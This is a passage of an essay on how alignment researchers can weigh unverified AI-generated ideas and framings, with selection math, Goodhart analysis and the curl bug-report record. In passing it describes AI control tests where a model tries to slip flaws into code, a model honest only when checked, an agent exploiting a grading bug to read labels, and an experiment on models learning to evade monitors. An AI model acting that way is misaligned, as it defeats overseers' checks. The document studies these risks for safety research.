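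The luminiferous aether, the supposed medium of light waves, had a more mixed record. In the 1860s James Clerk Maxwell used a mechanical model of the aether while developing his equations for electricity and magnetism, which physicists still use. But the idea also led physicists to ask questions about the aether itself, such as how fast the Earth moves through it. Michelson and Morley tried to detect that motion but didn't find the effect they expected. Until relativity displaced the aether, some physicists tried to save it by proposing that objects shrink slightly in their direction of travel.

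Both pictures were false, but the successes, unlike the dead ends, produced conclusions that people can state and check without the picture. Caloric doesn't appear in Carnot's limit on engines, and an engineer can measure how close a steam engine comes to that limit. Similarly, the aether doesn't appear in Maxwell's equations. The Earth's speed through the aether means nothing without the aether, though trying to measure it was worthwhile because the result counted against the framing. A researcher can apply this test in advance by removing the framing's terms from her conclusion and seeing whether anything checkable remains.

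The philosopher Catherine Elgin defends a stronger view, that some falsehoods, which she calls "felicitous falsehoods", are not defects. A review of her book *True Enough* gives the example of astronomers who calculate orbits as if each planet were a point with no size. On Elgin's account, such a fiction helps because it makes features it shares with the real planet easier to see. Her critics reply that the true parts of a model provide all the understanding, while the false parts are merely convenient. *Partial truth versus felicitous falsehoods* argues that Elgin is best read as claiming only that the falsehoods are useful as a means.

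Either reading supports using false models, but the astronomers have an advantage that Carnot lacked. They know that a planet isn't a point, and they know which calculations, such as those about tides, would go wrong if they treated it as one. A researcher who accepts an unverified framing from an AI system doesn't know in advance where the framing fails, and has to find out for herself.

### Framings that changed alignment research

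In 2019 Evan Hubinger and colleagues divided the alignment problem into outer alignment, which concerns whether the training objective is the one developers want, and inner alignment, which concerns whether the trained model pursues that objective. This distinction let people ask whether a model could do perfectly well in training while pursuing something else. Researchers later trained an agent on a video game in which a coin always lay at the right-hand end of the level. When they moved the coin, the agent often ran past it to the end. That result doesn't depend on Hubinger's framing, since the agent's behavior can be described without the words "inner alignment".

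Another framing lets people test safeguards without knowing whether a model has good motives. In 2023 Ryan Greenblatt and colleagues at Redwood Research, a non-profit, proposed that developers assume a model is trying to subvert them and ask whether their safeguards would still hold. In this approach, known as AI control, one team has a model try to slip flaws into computer code, and another tries to catch them. The assumption may be false of any given model, but safeguards that can contain a hostile model should also contain a well-meaning one of the same ability. The test works only if the attacking team is about as good as a hostile model would be.

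Cotton-Barratt's division of automated alignment work is too recent to have reorganised anything, but it lets him ask whether designing measurements or running experiments needs more help. He argues that AI companies will automate most of the experimental work anyway, because it requires nearly the same skills as making AI more capable. Speeding up that work is therefore not a priority, while working out what to measure becomes more valuable. This conclusion depends on the claim that the skills overlap, which readers can check without deciding whether his categories are the best ones.

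### Whether AI systems supply new framings

People devised all of these framings, but *Early Discoveries of Algorithm II* (Kulkarni, 2026) describes an attempt to get reformulations from AI. Kulkarni's system, Algorithmist, designs algorithms and proves things about them. Some agents write proofs, others review them, and one, the Aha Catalyst, only proposes surprising analogies and new ways to divide the problem. Kulkarni included this agent because language models are often much better at continuing a line of work than at finding the idea that changes its direction.

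Even so, he found that the agents were good at surveying the literature and combining known techniques but struggled to produce new concepts. When a reviewer exposed a flaw, the agents often patched the argument, much as some physicists had patched the aether theory. These are one researcher's impressions from a few case studies with models from early 2026.

One of Algorithmist's results is nevertheless a reframing. Kulkarni had asked for ways to sort people's data into groups that would protect their privacy and follow simple, understandable rules. The system separated the two requirements. Any private method can choose the centres of the groups, and a later step can turn those centres into rules without using the data again. Kulkarni is not an expert in this area and says some of the results may already be known. That possibility matters for a claim of originality, but much less to someone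 who wants to solve the problem.

In May 2026 OpenAI announced that an internal model had disproved a conjecture Paul Erdős made in 1946. Erdős had asked how many pairs among *n* points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart, and he believed that the maximum grows only slightly faster than *n*. The model found arrangements with at least *n*^(1+ε) such pairs, for some fixed ε above zero. Erdős's best arrangement was a square grid, whose points correspond to the Gaussian integers, the numbers *a* + *bi* where *a* and *b* are integers and *i* is the square root of −1. The model replaced the Gaussian integers with a sequence of ever larger number systems.

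*Remarks on the disproof of the unit distance conjecture* (Alon, Bloom and colleagues, 2026) collects the reactions of nine mathematicians. Timothy Gowers first misheard the news as a proof of the conjecture and spent an evening adjusting his view of the world. He was relieved to learn it was a disproof, because a proof would probably have needed a major new idea.

Gowers also sketches a way to measure how much a hint is worth. Suppose the shortest set of hints that would let an expert find a proof takes *k* bits to write down, and the expert then needs time *t* to finish. The difficulty of the proof is roughly

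2^*k* + *t*,

because an expert without hints could try all 2^*k* possibilities. A ten-bit hint can therefore spare her about a thousand attempts. For this problem, the first hint might be to look for a counterexample. That is a choice between two options, or one bit, but Gowers values it more highly because he had thought the conjecture very likely to be true. In information theory, learning something to which one gave probability *q* is worth log₂(1/*q*) bits, so for someone who gave a disproof one chance in sixteen, the hint is worth four.

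The hint doesn't appear as a premise in the finished proof. A reframing can be very useful in the same way without affecting whether the result is valid.

Opinions differ on how original the model was. Sébastien Bubeck, who leads OpenAI's work in mathematics, told Scientific American that it "did not invent something fundamentally new" (*OpenAI announces AI’s biggest math breakthrough yet*). In OpenAI's announcement, quoted in Physics World, the number theorist Arul Shankar credits current models with "original ingenious ideas". Either way, people learned from the result. Quanta Magazine reports that mathematicians substantially improved it within weeks. The Decoder's *AI keeps cracking unsolved math problems and mathematicians have mixed feelings* reports that researchers took only a week to adapt the technique and disprove another major conjecture.

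In October OpenAI released 722 AI-written manuscripts in 372 families of problems. Xie (2026), in *What the Machine Invented*, searched 38 of the most prominent families for methods that might be useful elsewhere. Some methods appeared to be new, and many applied an established method in a new setting, but the survey found no new foundational theory. These judgments come from AI readings of manuscripts that nobody had peer-reviewed, and "new" means only that the search found no precedent. Still, Xie reports using a lemma from one manuscript to extend that manuscript's result on the size of logical circuits from one depth to every fixed depth, with a proof to follow in a separate paper.

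Klainerman (2026), in *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?*, thinks these achievements don't show that AI can invent concepts. He contrasts Abel, who proved that no general formula of the usual kind solves equations of degree five or higher, with Galois, who explained why by studying the symmetries of their solutions. Mathematicians have largely forgotten Abel's proof, while Galois's framework transformed algebra. Klainerman disagrees with Jacob Tsimerman, a 2026 Fields Medallist, who predicts that AI will propose "insightful definitions" within a few years. *Assessing LLMs' mathematical abilities requires understanding the various mechanisms of mathematical creativity* (2026) argues that more computing power only lets AI search more thoroughly among kinds of object that people have already specified. The paper concedes that this is a bet, and that an AI system could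 prove it wrong by producing one new kind of object.

Nobody seems likely to settle the bet soon. *First Proof Second Batch* (2026), which tests AI systems on unpublished problems, has no concrete proposal for measuring whether the systems produce useful definitions or frameworks. Cotton-Barratt suggests benchmarks for conceptual research in general, but someone would have to design them. *Proof Perplexity* (2026) notes that one reader may see a step as a mere recombination of known results while another sees it as a new opening.

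Carnot's own work shows why this distinction is hard to make. His most original idea was the reversible process, in which heat flows across temperature differences so small that it could just as easily flow back. Norton traces the idea to Carnot's father, Lazare, who had shown that ordinary machines work best when they avoid shocks and move reversibly. If Norton is right, one of the most important concepts in physics began as a recombination, though nobody can know whether Carnot would have found it without his father's example.

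By October 2026, there was good evidence that AI systems could supply useful recombinations, and no clear case of one supplying a framework like Galois's. A researcher who is stuck may need only a recombination. But nearly all the evidence comes from mathematics, where a proof eventually shows whether a surprising approach works. An alignment researcher may follow a poor framing for years without learning that it is poor.

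### What a framing hides

Critics can object that a framing also directs attention away from things without its user noticing. Gowers gives a clear example. A proof of Erdős's conjecture would also have settled a closely related one, which mathematicians had since proved by other means. He took this as a sign that Erdős's conjecture was true as well, and it never occurred to him to look for a counterexample. Thomas Bloom, another of the nine, thinks that most of the human effort on the problem went into trying to prove the conjecture.

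Alignment researchers have had similar worries about their own framings. Alex Turner argued in 2022 that dividing the alignment problem into inner and outer alignment had turned one hard problem into two even harder ones.

The honesty idea from the earlier invented example has the same weakness. Suppose the AI system describes the problem as getting honesty trained on easy questions to extend to harder ones. The team builds harder and harder tests, but all of them have answer keys, so the 25% limit calculated earlier applies. If everyone is thinking about difficulty, it may not occur to them that a model could be honest only where it expects a check.

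The usual reply is that people can ask for rival framings and compare them. The team could ask a different AI system for a description of the problem that implies it is a mistake to think in terms of distance. The second system might propose sorting questions by whether the model expects anyone to check its answer. The team could then use both descriptions to design an experiment that it would not have thought of from either one alone.

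| | Model expects a check | Model expects no check |
|---|---|---|
| Easy questions | Both predict honesty | Distance predicts honesty, checking predicts lies |
| Hard questions | Distance predicts lies, checking predicts honesty | Both predict lies |

The team has the answers to all four sets of questions but leads the model to believe that nobody can grade the two on the right. If the model lies on easy questions that it thinks nobody can grade, the original description left out something important. The team can draw that conclusion without accepting either framing.

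Rival descriptions don't remove the problem, because they can share an assumption. Both of these treat honesty as a property of the model and the question, so neither would lead the team to ask whether the model lies more to some people than to others. Rivals from one AI system may also resemble each other, as the agents' methods did in Anthropic's August study. Using several systems may help, as may asking people who disagree with the team. Sometimes the best rival requires no insight. For example, anyone could have told Gowers to try assuming the opposite.

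### Objections and reassurances

A good objection takes less work to use than a framing, because the researcher knows where to look. Algorithmist produced one to a 2020 paper that Kulkarni co-wrote. The paper gave a method for publishing items from many people's data while protecting each person's privacy. Its proof included the claim that adding or removing one person could change the underlying tally by no more than a fixed amount. After several rounds of review, Algorithmist constructed a three-item counterexample in which the change was larger. A reader can check an example that small without trusting the system. Kulkarni and the other co-authors acknowledge the flaw.

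If the objection had been wrong, the reader would have lost the time it took to check. A reassurance, by contrast, gives people a reason to stop checking. Suppose an inspection takes a day and has a 50% chance of finding a flaw if there is one, and that missing the flaw would waste 200 days of the team's work. The team loses one day to a wrong objection. If a wrong reassurance persuades the team to skip the inspection, it saves that day but gives up a 50% chance of saving 200, for an expected loss of 99 days.

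In the honesty example, an AI system might object that the internal pattern the team has found tracks what most people believe rather than what is true. The team can test this by collecting questions on which popular belief is wrong and checking whether the pattern matches the belief or the truth. If the objection is mistaken, the team loses only an afternoon. If the system instead says that the pattern has held across six subjects and a seventh test would be a waste of time, the team might never run the test that would have exposed the problem.

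The asymmetry no longer holds when there are many objections. At a day each, inspecting 300 objections would take more time than the flaw would waste. Kulkarni warns that AI reviewers can contradict each other, repeat one criticism in different words, or focus on minor issues while missing the main one. Algorithmist uses another agent to merge and rank its reviewers' criticisms, but that agent could discard the one that matters.

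An objection also fails to help when people accept it without inspecting it. Bloom suggests that some experts may have considered the approach that eventually disproved Erdős's conjecture and dismissed it with the thought that "this can never work". A wrong objection like this can lead a field to drop a good idea, perhaps without anyone noticing. The risk is greater if the objection comes from a system that argues persuasively. Researchers can't yet inspect some alignment objections, because they concern how a model far more capable than today's would behave. A team can write these objections down and return to them later, but it will abandon every proposal if it treats them all as decisive.

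Objections can even reassure a team. If an AI system raises ten problems with a safety plan and the team fixes them all, the team may assume the rest of the plan is sound, although the system's output did not indicate this and the system may not have examined the rest. The team would reduce this risk by asking which parts the system checked and then inspecting some of the others.

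## Searching many ideas when bad ones are cheap to discard

People who make the third argument for unverified ideas accept that most such ideas are bad. An AI system can produce hundreds of ideas at almost no expense, so a team can discard nearly all of them and still benefit if a few are very good.

Searching many ideas only works if discarding a bad one takes little effort. The AI system may write an idea in seconds, but somebody still has to read it, decide whether it is worth testing, and perhaps test it.

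### What each extra idea is worth

Suppose a team reads every idea, decides whether it looks promising, and tests it if it does. Let

- *p* be the share of ideas that are good,
- *V* the value of a good idea once the team has found it,
- *c* the cost of reading an idea,
- *t* the cost of testing one,
- *s* the chance that a good idea passes screening, and
- *f* the chance that a bad idea passes screening.

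If the test recognises every good idea, the average net value of an idea is

*p*·*s*·*V* − *c* − [*p*·*s* + (1 − *p*)·*f*]·*t*.

The first term is the benefit from good ideas that pass screening. The expression in brackets is the share of all ideas, good and bad, that pass and so need testing.

In an invented example, two ideas in a hundred are good, and a good idea is worth 1,000 researcher-hours. Reading an idea takes half an hour and testing it takes 20 hours. Two teams each read 1,000 ideas and choose which to test. One team picks 60% of the good ideas and 20% of the bad ones, while the other tosses a coin for each idea.

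| | Moderate screening | Coin toss |
|---|---|---|
| Good ideas that pass | 12 of 20 | 10 of 20 |
| Bad ideas that pass | 196 of 980 | 490 of 980 |
| Value of the good ideas | 12,000 hours | 10,000 hours |
| Reading | 500 hours | 500 hours |
| Testing | 4,160 hours | 10,000 hours |
| Net gain | 7,340 hours | −500 hours |

The first team gains 7.34 hours per idea, even though it misses eight of the 20 good ones. The second loses half an hour per idea, which is its reading time. With these numbers, a random idea is worth 20 hours on average and takes 20 hours to test, so testing at random breaks even and any gain comes from screening. The net value simplifies to 19.6·(*s* − *f*) − 0.5. Screening that passes good ideas only three percentage points more often than bad ones would therefore be worth the reading time, though whether people or AI models can screen research ideas even that well is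 an empirical question.

The result is more sensitive to the share of good ideas. If the first team's screening stays the same but fewer than about eight ideas in a thousand are good, the team loses time, on average, on each idea it reads.

So far no bad idea has survived the test. Let *e* be the chance that a bad idea passes the test, and *H* the harm if the team then relies on it. The team has to subtract

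(1 − *p*)·*f*·*e*·*H*.

If the test wrongly passes 5% of bad ideas, the first team breaks even when *H* is about 749 hours, which is less than a good idea is worth. The break-even point is this low because bad ideas heavily outnumber good ones. Of the original 1,000 ideas, 12 good ones and about ten bad ones survive screening and testing, so nearly half of the ideas the team ends up believing are wrong.

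That may be tolerable if a wrong idea wastes a month of somebody's work, but it would be a terrible way to choose safeguards for a powerful AI system. The team can do better by running a second 20-hour test on the 22 or so ideas that passed the first. If the second test also wrongly passes 5% of bad ideas, and its mistakes are independent of the first test's, the break-even harm rises to about 14,000 hours. If both tests measure the same flawed proxy, they will mostly pass the same bad ideas, and the second test will add little.

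### Picking the best idea by a noisy score

Teams with hundreds of ideas often rank them and work on the top one. Suppose each idea's score is its true quality plus an error, with the two independent and normally distributed. Let *ρ* be the share of the variation in scores that comes from quality.

A high score is then partly a sign of quality and partly a sign of luck. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) gives the formula for separating them. If an idea scores *x* above the average, its expected quality is only *ρ*·*x* above the average. Among 100 ideas, the highest score is typically about 2.5 standard deviations above the mean. Because errors widen the spread, one standard deviation of the scores equals 1/√*ρ* standard deviations of quality. The winner's expected quality is therefore

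*ρ* · 2.5/√*ρ* = 2.5·√*ρ*

standard deviations above the average idea.

For a score that is mostly noise, with *ρ* = 0.1, that comes to 0.79. For a good score, with *ρ* = 0.8, it is 2.24. The same calculation for other numbers of ideas gives:

| Number of ideas | *ρ* = 0.1 | *ρ* = 0.8 | Perfect score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.49 | 1.38 | 1.54 |
| 100 | 0.79 | 2.24 | 2.51 |
| 10,000 | 1.22 | 3.44 | 3.85 |

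A team with the good score does better choosing among ten ideas than a team with the poor score does choosing among 10,000. Every column still rises with the number of ideas, so a bigger search always helps a little if errors are normally distributed and scoring uses no resources.

This last conclusion can fail if the errors are *heavy-tailed*, meaning that very large errors are much more common than in a normal distribution. Suppose a grader scores ideas sensibly from 0 to 10, except that one idea in a thousand triggers a bug and receives 100. If a team scores ten ideas, there is a 1% chance that any of them triggers the bug. If it scores 10,000, about ten almost certainly will, and the team's top ten will probably consist largely of those ideas. They are no better than average, so the larger search has removed the benefit of ranking. In Anthropic's April study, an agent found a bug of roughly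 this kind, which let it read correct labels off the scoring system.

*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves a general version for scores that equal true value plus an independent error. If the error has a sufficiently heavier tail than the value, an item's expected true value falls back to the average as its score gets very high, because such a score is more likely to come from a huge error than from high true value. If the error's tail is light enough and true value has no ceiling, expected true value keeps rising with the score.

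They also simulated choosing the highest scorer from up to 65,536 samples. In nearly all simulations, true value accounted for 80% of the variation in scores, as in the better column above. With normal errors, the winner's true value kept rising with the number of samples. With moderately heavy-tailed errors, it rose at first, but in five of six cases it began to fall at around 100 to 1,000 samples. With the most extreme errors they tried, selection never helped noticeably. A team could therefore find a high *ρ* on a small batch and still be misled when it scales up the search.

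Selection can even make outcomes worse. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) shows that when the gap between a measure and the goal follows a power law, the measure can become negatively correlated with the goal, and it may be critical to stop maximising the measure.

*Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (2026) reaches the more reassuring conclusion that choosing the best of *n* samples avoids the most severe form of this failure if the scores have "sub-Weibull" tails. That class includes some moderately heavy tails but not the ones that caused the decline in the simulations, so the results are compatible. Kwa and colleagues also examined the scores of two open reward models (models trained to grade chatbot replies) and found no clear evidence of heavy tails in either. One model graded only random strings of text,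 while the other also graded chatbot-written text. Scores for research ideas may behave differently, especially if an AI system has learned to write ideas that convince its graders.

A simple precaution is to cap the scores, since Kwa and colleagues note that a bounded score prevents the problem they describe. If the buggy grader's scores were capped at 10, ideas that trigger the bug would only tie with the best real ones. The team would still have to test several of the top-scoring ideas to find out which are real.

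### The best of several research ideas

One experiment shows how much better an AI system's best research idea can be than its average one, though on an unusual measure. In *Can Frontier Auto Researchers Reconstruct Human Research Decisions in AI?*, Si, Chu and colleagues (2026) took 152 papers chosen for oral presentation at ICLR, a leading machine-learning conference. For each paper, they gave an AI agent a broad topic, such as "Agent Safety", and the earlier research that the paper had drawn on. The agent could then propose any number of ideas. It had no internet access and ran on Claude Sonnet 4.5, an older model whose training data ended before the papers appeared.

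The team turned the human researchers' idea into a checklist covering the problem, the gap in existing work, the motivation and the method. A language model marked each item as a match (1), a partial match (0.5) or a miss (0). The average score was 0.15 across all the agent's ideas and 0.29 for the best idea per paper.

Generating several ideas and keeping the best nearly doubled the score, but Si and colleagues identified the best idea afterwards, by comparing every idea with the human paper. A team with an unsolved problem has no human paper to compare against. It would score 0.29 on this measure with perfect selection and close to 0.15 with random selection.

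The score also measures agreement with human choices rather than quality. An idea that takes a completely different approach gets close to zero, even if it would have worked better. Si and colleagues chose this measure because nobody can establish the value of new research without extensive validation. The results therefore can't supply the *p* or *V* in the formula, and a score of 0.29 doesn't mean 29% of the ideas were good.

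Even the agents' best ideas fully matched only 12% of the items about the method, compared with 42% of those about the problem. In samples of 20 papers of each kind, agents scored 0.49 on empirical analysis, 0.32 on new methods and 0.18 on benchmarks and evaluation. This pattern is discouraging if Cotton-Barratt is right that alignment research most needs help with deciding what to measure. But there may be more reasonable ways to design a benchmark than to analyse a known phenomenon, in which case an agent would often disagree with people without being worse.

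### Duplicates and ideas that are too similar

A thousand ideas are worth much less if they are variations on 20. Si and colleagues noticed that their agent tended to build ideas by combining elements of the papers it was given. In a sample of 20 they checked by hand, 17 of the agent's ideas fitted this pattern and none of the corresponding human ideas did. A language model that classified the full set put the share at 78.4%. Recombination can be valuable, as the mathematical examples showed, but agents that draw on the same few papers will tend to repeat the same combinations.

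The best evidence on diversity comes from business ideas. *AI and Its Impact on Creativity and Diversity* (2026) compared products that people and language models invented for college students, each meant to sell for less than $50. Judged by whether consumers said they would buy them, the models' ideas were better on average and seven times as likely to be in the top tenth. But they were less novel individually and less varied as a set.

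Lower variety reduces the number of chances to find an exceptional idea. If 100 ideas amount to ten distinct ones, the best will be about 1.5 standard deviations above average instead of 2.5, even if the scoring identifies it perfectly. Lower variety also wastes effort, because a second copy of a good idea adds nothing and still takes time to read and perhaps test. In the earlier example, suppose that half of the good ideas that pass screening repeat one the team already has, and the team tests them all anyway. The gain falls from 7.34 hours per idea to 1.34. If fewer than about 39% of the good ideas that pass screening are new, the search takes more time than it saves.

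The product researchers restored diversity to nearly human levels by pooling ideas from different companies' models, varying the prompts with different personas or constraints, and using agents that deliberately explored widely. Generating many more ideas also steadily improved coverage of the possibilities. This makes sense for products, where a model can produce another idea for almost nothing, but it shifts the work to whoever has to sort through the extra ideas.

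Starting with varied ideas may not be enough to keep a search varied, since the agents in Anthropic's August study soon converged even when they began from different human proposals. Convergence is fine if the scoreboard measures the right thing, but a team that doubts it does would want to keep some of the lower-scoring approaches.

### Generating papers in bulk and voting on them

A contributor to an online forum for alignment research has proposed doing this on a large scale. The contributor gave an automated research assistant two papers, one on auctioning sponsored questions in chatbots and one on incomplete contracts and alignment, and a sentence describing the problem. The assistant wrote four complete papers in about half an hour. The contributor then ran it on well-known alignment papers and published the results. One generated paper treats each category of harm as a separate constraint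 in training, with its own penalty. Another proposes that disagreement in a debate between AI systems should trigger an expert audit.

The contributor admits that the papers are flawed, with assumptions that don't hold and conclusions that don't follow, but argues that their expected value is above zero and that the work might not get done otherwise. The contributor proposes that voters select the most promising papers, an annotator suggest revisions and a committee approve the result. People or AI systems could fill any of these roles, though the contributor thinks people probably still need to be involved.

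A paper can have positive expected value and still not be worth reading. If a single assistant produced four papers every half hour, and each took half an hour to read, four people would have to read continuously to keep up. A complete paper with equations would probably take longer than that to read.

Voting would help if voters made independent mistakes. Suppose a single reader's score is mostly noise, with *ρ* = 0.1. Averaging the scores of 36 independent readers would raise *ρ* to 0.8, because their errors would largely cancel. But at half an hour each, 36 readers would spend 18 hours on every paper, almost as long as the 20-hour test in the earlier example, so the team might as well test the papers instead.

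AI voters would remove most of that expense, but they are likely to share errors. For example, a well-written paper with a subtly wrong assumption could fool them all. If half of the variance in each voter's error comes from a shared bias, no number of voters can raise *ρ* above about 0.18. The paper they rated highest out of 100 would then be only about 1.1 standard deviations above average.

The proposal would look much better if a test replaced the vote. When a generated paper makes a claim about how a training method behaves, an agent could test the claim on a small model and automatically reject the paper if the claim fails. However, many of the published examples are economic models of oversight, for which a decisive experiment is harder to identify.

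### How much work it takes to say no

Several groups have already had to handle large numbers of AI-written submissions. The maintainers of curl, a free program that billions of devices use to transfer data, have published the most detailed record of this. They used to pay rewards for reports of security flaws. Each report resembled an unverified idea because it might be very valuable, but the maintainers had no particular reason to trust the person who sent it.

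In *Death by a thousand slops* (2025), curl's lead developer, Daniel Stenberg, wrote that each report occupied three or four members of a seven-person team for between half an hour and three hours each. That amounts to 1.5 to 12 person-hours per report. About 5% of the reports in the first half of 2025 described genuine vulnerabilities, so the team worked roughly 30 to 240 hours for each one it confirmed. In the invented example, the gain disappears once reading takes 7.84 hours per idea, which is within curl's range, although some of the team's work was closer to testing than to reading.

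Stenberg identified only about a fifth of those reports as AI "slop". Many others were wrong, and he suspected that AI had misled the people who wrote them. In *The end of the curl bug-bounty* (2026), he reported that the share of reports confirmed as vulnerabilities had fallen from above 15% in earlier years to below 5%. A similar threefold fall in the example's share of good ideas, from 2% to 0.67%, would turn a gain of 7.34 hours per idea into a loss of about half an hour.

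Quick filters didn't work. According to the technology news site LWN, Stenberg required people to declare whether they had used AI, but they stopped admitting it after three or four reports. He banned offenders, but they could return the next day under new accounts. In January 2026 curl stopped paying rewards.

The flood of bad reports then ended, but the team still had a heavy workload. According to Stenberg's *High-Quality Chaos* (2026), by April nearly every report involved AI, about 15% to 16% were confirmed vulnerabilities, and many of the rest identified ordinary bugs. Reports were arriving at about twice the 2025 rate, and they included detailed duplicates. In a later post, Stenberg said that the project was receiving more than one report a day, that he was spending almost all his time on them, and that his wife was worried about his hours.

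The formula implies that curl should welcome better reports, since they are worth more on average, but it applies only if the team can always find another hour as easily as the last. A small team has a fixed number of hours, and once those run out, extra reports wait, even if they are excellent.

The same record contains good evidence that searching with AI can be worthwhile. Stenberg credits AI tools with prompting between 200 and 300 fixes to curl over eight to ten months, including perhaps a dozen or more for confirmed vulnerabilities. He argues in *ignore the slop* that refusing AI-written reports would leave users less safe. He also welcomes the working demonstrations of flaws that these reports now often include, which make them easier to verify. Judging which findings are real is harder to delegate to AI. When someone scanned curl with Anthropic's Mythos model in May 2026, the output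 listed five "confirmed" vulnerabilities. Stenberg's team spent several hours on them and found one minor vulnerability, one ordinary bug and three false alarms.

Forums can reject a submission in much less time than the half-hour in the example. A moderator of the forum that hosts the bulk-generation proposal wrote that the site was receiving about a dozen obviously AI-written posts a day, and that moderators spent five to 15 minutes a day skimming and rejecting them, or roughly a minute per post. The moderator explained that they managed this by not trying to work out which ideas had merit, which would have taken hours.

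The reading effort *c* is therefore low on the forum, but nobody knows *s*, the chance that a good idea gets through. One user objected that somebody might spend weeks guiding an AI system to a good piece of alignment research, only for moderators to reject it as junk. The moderator replied that current models can't yet produce such research. If so, the forum loses very little now, but the policy will exclude more good research as models improve, and moderators who reject posts for their style may not notice.

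Readers bear some of the burden as well. In *Wholly AI generated posts should not be allowed on the EA Forum*, a daily reader of a discussion site for the effective altruism movement complained of facing 15 to 20 posts a day, mostly long, vaguely titled and by new users. Just reading the titles was tiring enough to make the reader want to leave. SocArXiv, a site where social scientists share papers before peer review, stopped accepting most papers about AI for about three months from November 2025. Its director, Cohen (2026), explains in *SocArXiv releases AI policy* that one purpose was to ease pressure on the moderators. Rejecting a whole topic takes almost no reading, but it also excludes good papers.

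The curl project can discard bad code changes with little human effort. People can propose changes to its code as well as report flaws in it, and in January 2026 Stenberg said that AI slop had not become a problem among the proposed changes. Around 200 automatic checks run on each one, and no maintainer needs to look at it until it passes. Anthropic's agents could likewise try about 150 methods per failure in the August study because a benchmark scored each one. The search argument's premise that bad ideas are easy to discard is most plausible for ideas that machines can reject in this way, and least plausible for conceptual ideas, which somebody has to read and think about.

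Still, the trouble at curl and on the forums arose partly because people could generate a report in minutes, perhaps earn a reward, and leave someone else to spend hours checking it. A research team that runs its own search does both the generating and the checking, so it has good reason to stop when the search becomes a waste of time. It can also leave ideas unread. Curl's maintainers can't safely do that with reports, because an unread one might describe a real vulnerability that an attacker could also find. In the invented example, each idea takes an average of 4.66 hours to read and, if necessary, test, so a team with 233 hours a month can handle 50 ideas. It has no reason to generate more unless it can quickly choose which 50 to read.

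## How well people and models pick good ideas before testing

A team that can handle 50 ideas a month has to choose them from short descriptions, before anyone has run an experiment. Some studies of how well people and AI models choose compare those choices with the results of carrying out the ideas. Others can only compare them with the choices of other experts, and most of the evidence on alignment ideas comes from this second kind of study.

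### Ideas that experts rated before and after the work

In a well-known early study, *Can LLMs Generate Novel Research Ideas?* (2024), Si, Yang and Hashimoto recruited more than 100 researchers in natural language processing, the study of how computers handle text. Some wrote research ideas, and others reviewed these alongside a language model's ideas without knowing which were which. On a scale of 1 to 10, reviewers gave the model's ideas an average of 5.64 for novelty and the experts' ideas 4.84, but they rated the model's ideas slightly lower for feasibility. Agreement between reviewers was only about 56%, on a measure where guessing would give 50%.

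The same three researchers then tested whether the ratings held up once the ideas were carried out. In *The Ideation–Execution Gap* (2025), 43 researchers each carried out one randomly assigned idea from either the experts or the model. Each spent more than 100 hours on the project and wrote a four-page paper, which other experts reviewed without knowing where the idea had come from. Scores for the model's ideas fell significantly more than scores for the experts' ideas on novelty, excitement, effectiveness and overall quality. The model's lead disappeared, and on many measures the human ideas scored higher.

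So the first reviewers were biased towards the model's ideas as well as inconsistent. A team that chooses between human and AI ideas on first impressions would pick too many AI ideas. For a team that chooses only among AI ideas, this bias may do little harm, because overrating every idea by the same amount doesn't change their order. That team needs to know whether the AI ideas with the best first ratings also turned out best, and comparing averages can't show this.

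Both studies used models that are now old, and 43 projects is a small sample. The second study took at least 4,300 hours of skilled work, which helps explain why there are few others like it.

### Predicting which method will work

Using experiments that somebody has already run takes less work than running new ones. In *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models* (2025), Wen, Si and colleagues took pairs of ideas with the same goal, such as two ways to trick a model into breaking its rules, and asked judges which idea had scored better on a set of benchmarks. They tested the judges on 1,585 pairs from papers that appeared after their base model's training data ended.

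On pairs of ideas from natural language processing, human experts chose correctly 48.9% of the time, no better than chance. OpenAI's o3, a leading model at the time, also did no better than chance on the full set, even when it could look up related papers. The team then trained another model, GPT-4.1, on 6,000 pairs with known results and let it search the literature. This system chose correctly on 64.4% of the pairs the experts had judged and 77% of the full set. On unpublished ideas, including some from an AI system, it scored 63.6%.

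These percentages measure accuracy, because each pair has a known winner. They suggest that experts' intuitions about which method will work can be very poor. This fits the April experiment at Anthropic, where several successful ideas came from directions the researchers had expected to fail. The percentages also suggest that a model can learn to do better from a large record of past results. Alignment researchers could build such a record for problems with benchmarks, such as deception under pressure, but not for eliciting latent knowledge, where no proposal has ever received a score.

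Citations are available for almost any published paper, but they are a weaker measure of success. In *TastyBench*, Mahajan and colleagues (2025) asked models to predict which of two papers would gain citations faster, and found leading models quite bad at it. The researchers suspect that citations are a flawed measure of research quality.

More recent models do well when they can learn from results as they go. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) gave 20 models eight problems in AI research, including choosing training data and making a model resist adversarial prompts. Each model decided only which experiment to run next and what to conclude from it. A separate agent wrote and ran the code, so that the score would reflect the choice of experiments more than programming skill. Each attempt was limited to 40 hours of computing on a single chip. At least two human experts worked on each problem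 under the same limits, and the best human attempt became the baseline.

The main measure is the computing time the baseline needed to reach a given score, divided by the time the model needed. Claude Opus 5.5 averaged 2.3 (95% confidence interval 1.15 to 4.37), and each attempt cost about a thirtieth as much as a human attempt. The best models have doubled their scores on this measure about every three months since December 2025. The quality of their final results, regardless of computing time, has doubled only about every 15 months.

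This is good evidence that a model can direct experiments on a problem that already has a score, but much weaker evidence about how well it can screen ideas before testing. Jaffe and Sherburn chose tasks for their quick feedback and supplied the problem themselves. A model that starts with a poor experiment can see the bad result and try something else, whereas someone screening untested proposals has no results to learn from.

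### Ten researchers and 135 safety proposals

A proposed safety project usually takes months of work to produce a result. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) therefore measured whether experienced safety researchers agree about which proposals are good, and whether models can predict their preferences.

The team started with 93 proposals that researchers had written for the Anthropic Fellows Program, a four-month research fellowship. Claude Opus 4.6 inferred questions that might have prompted them, and the team added some questions of its own and kept 45 in total. The model then wrote 80 new proposals for each question. AI graders, with some human review, cut the 80 to three, partly by favouring those that most resembled the human proposals. This left 135 proposals.

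One of the questions is how to anticipate attacks that a safety evaluation never tried but a scheming model might use. One proposed experiment would show a model transcripts of its own earlier work under monitoring, including side effects such as delays, and measure whether it then got better at evading the monitor. The other proposals in the set are also plans for experiments.

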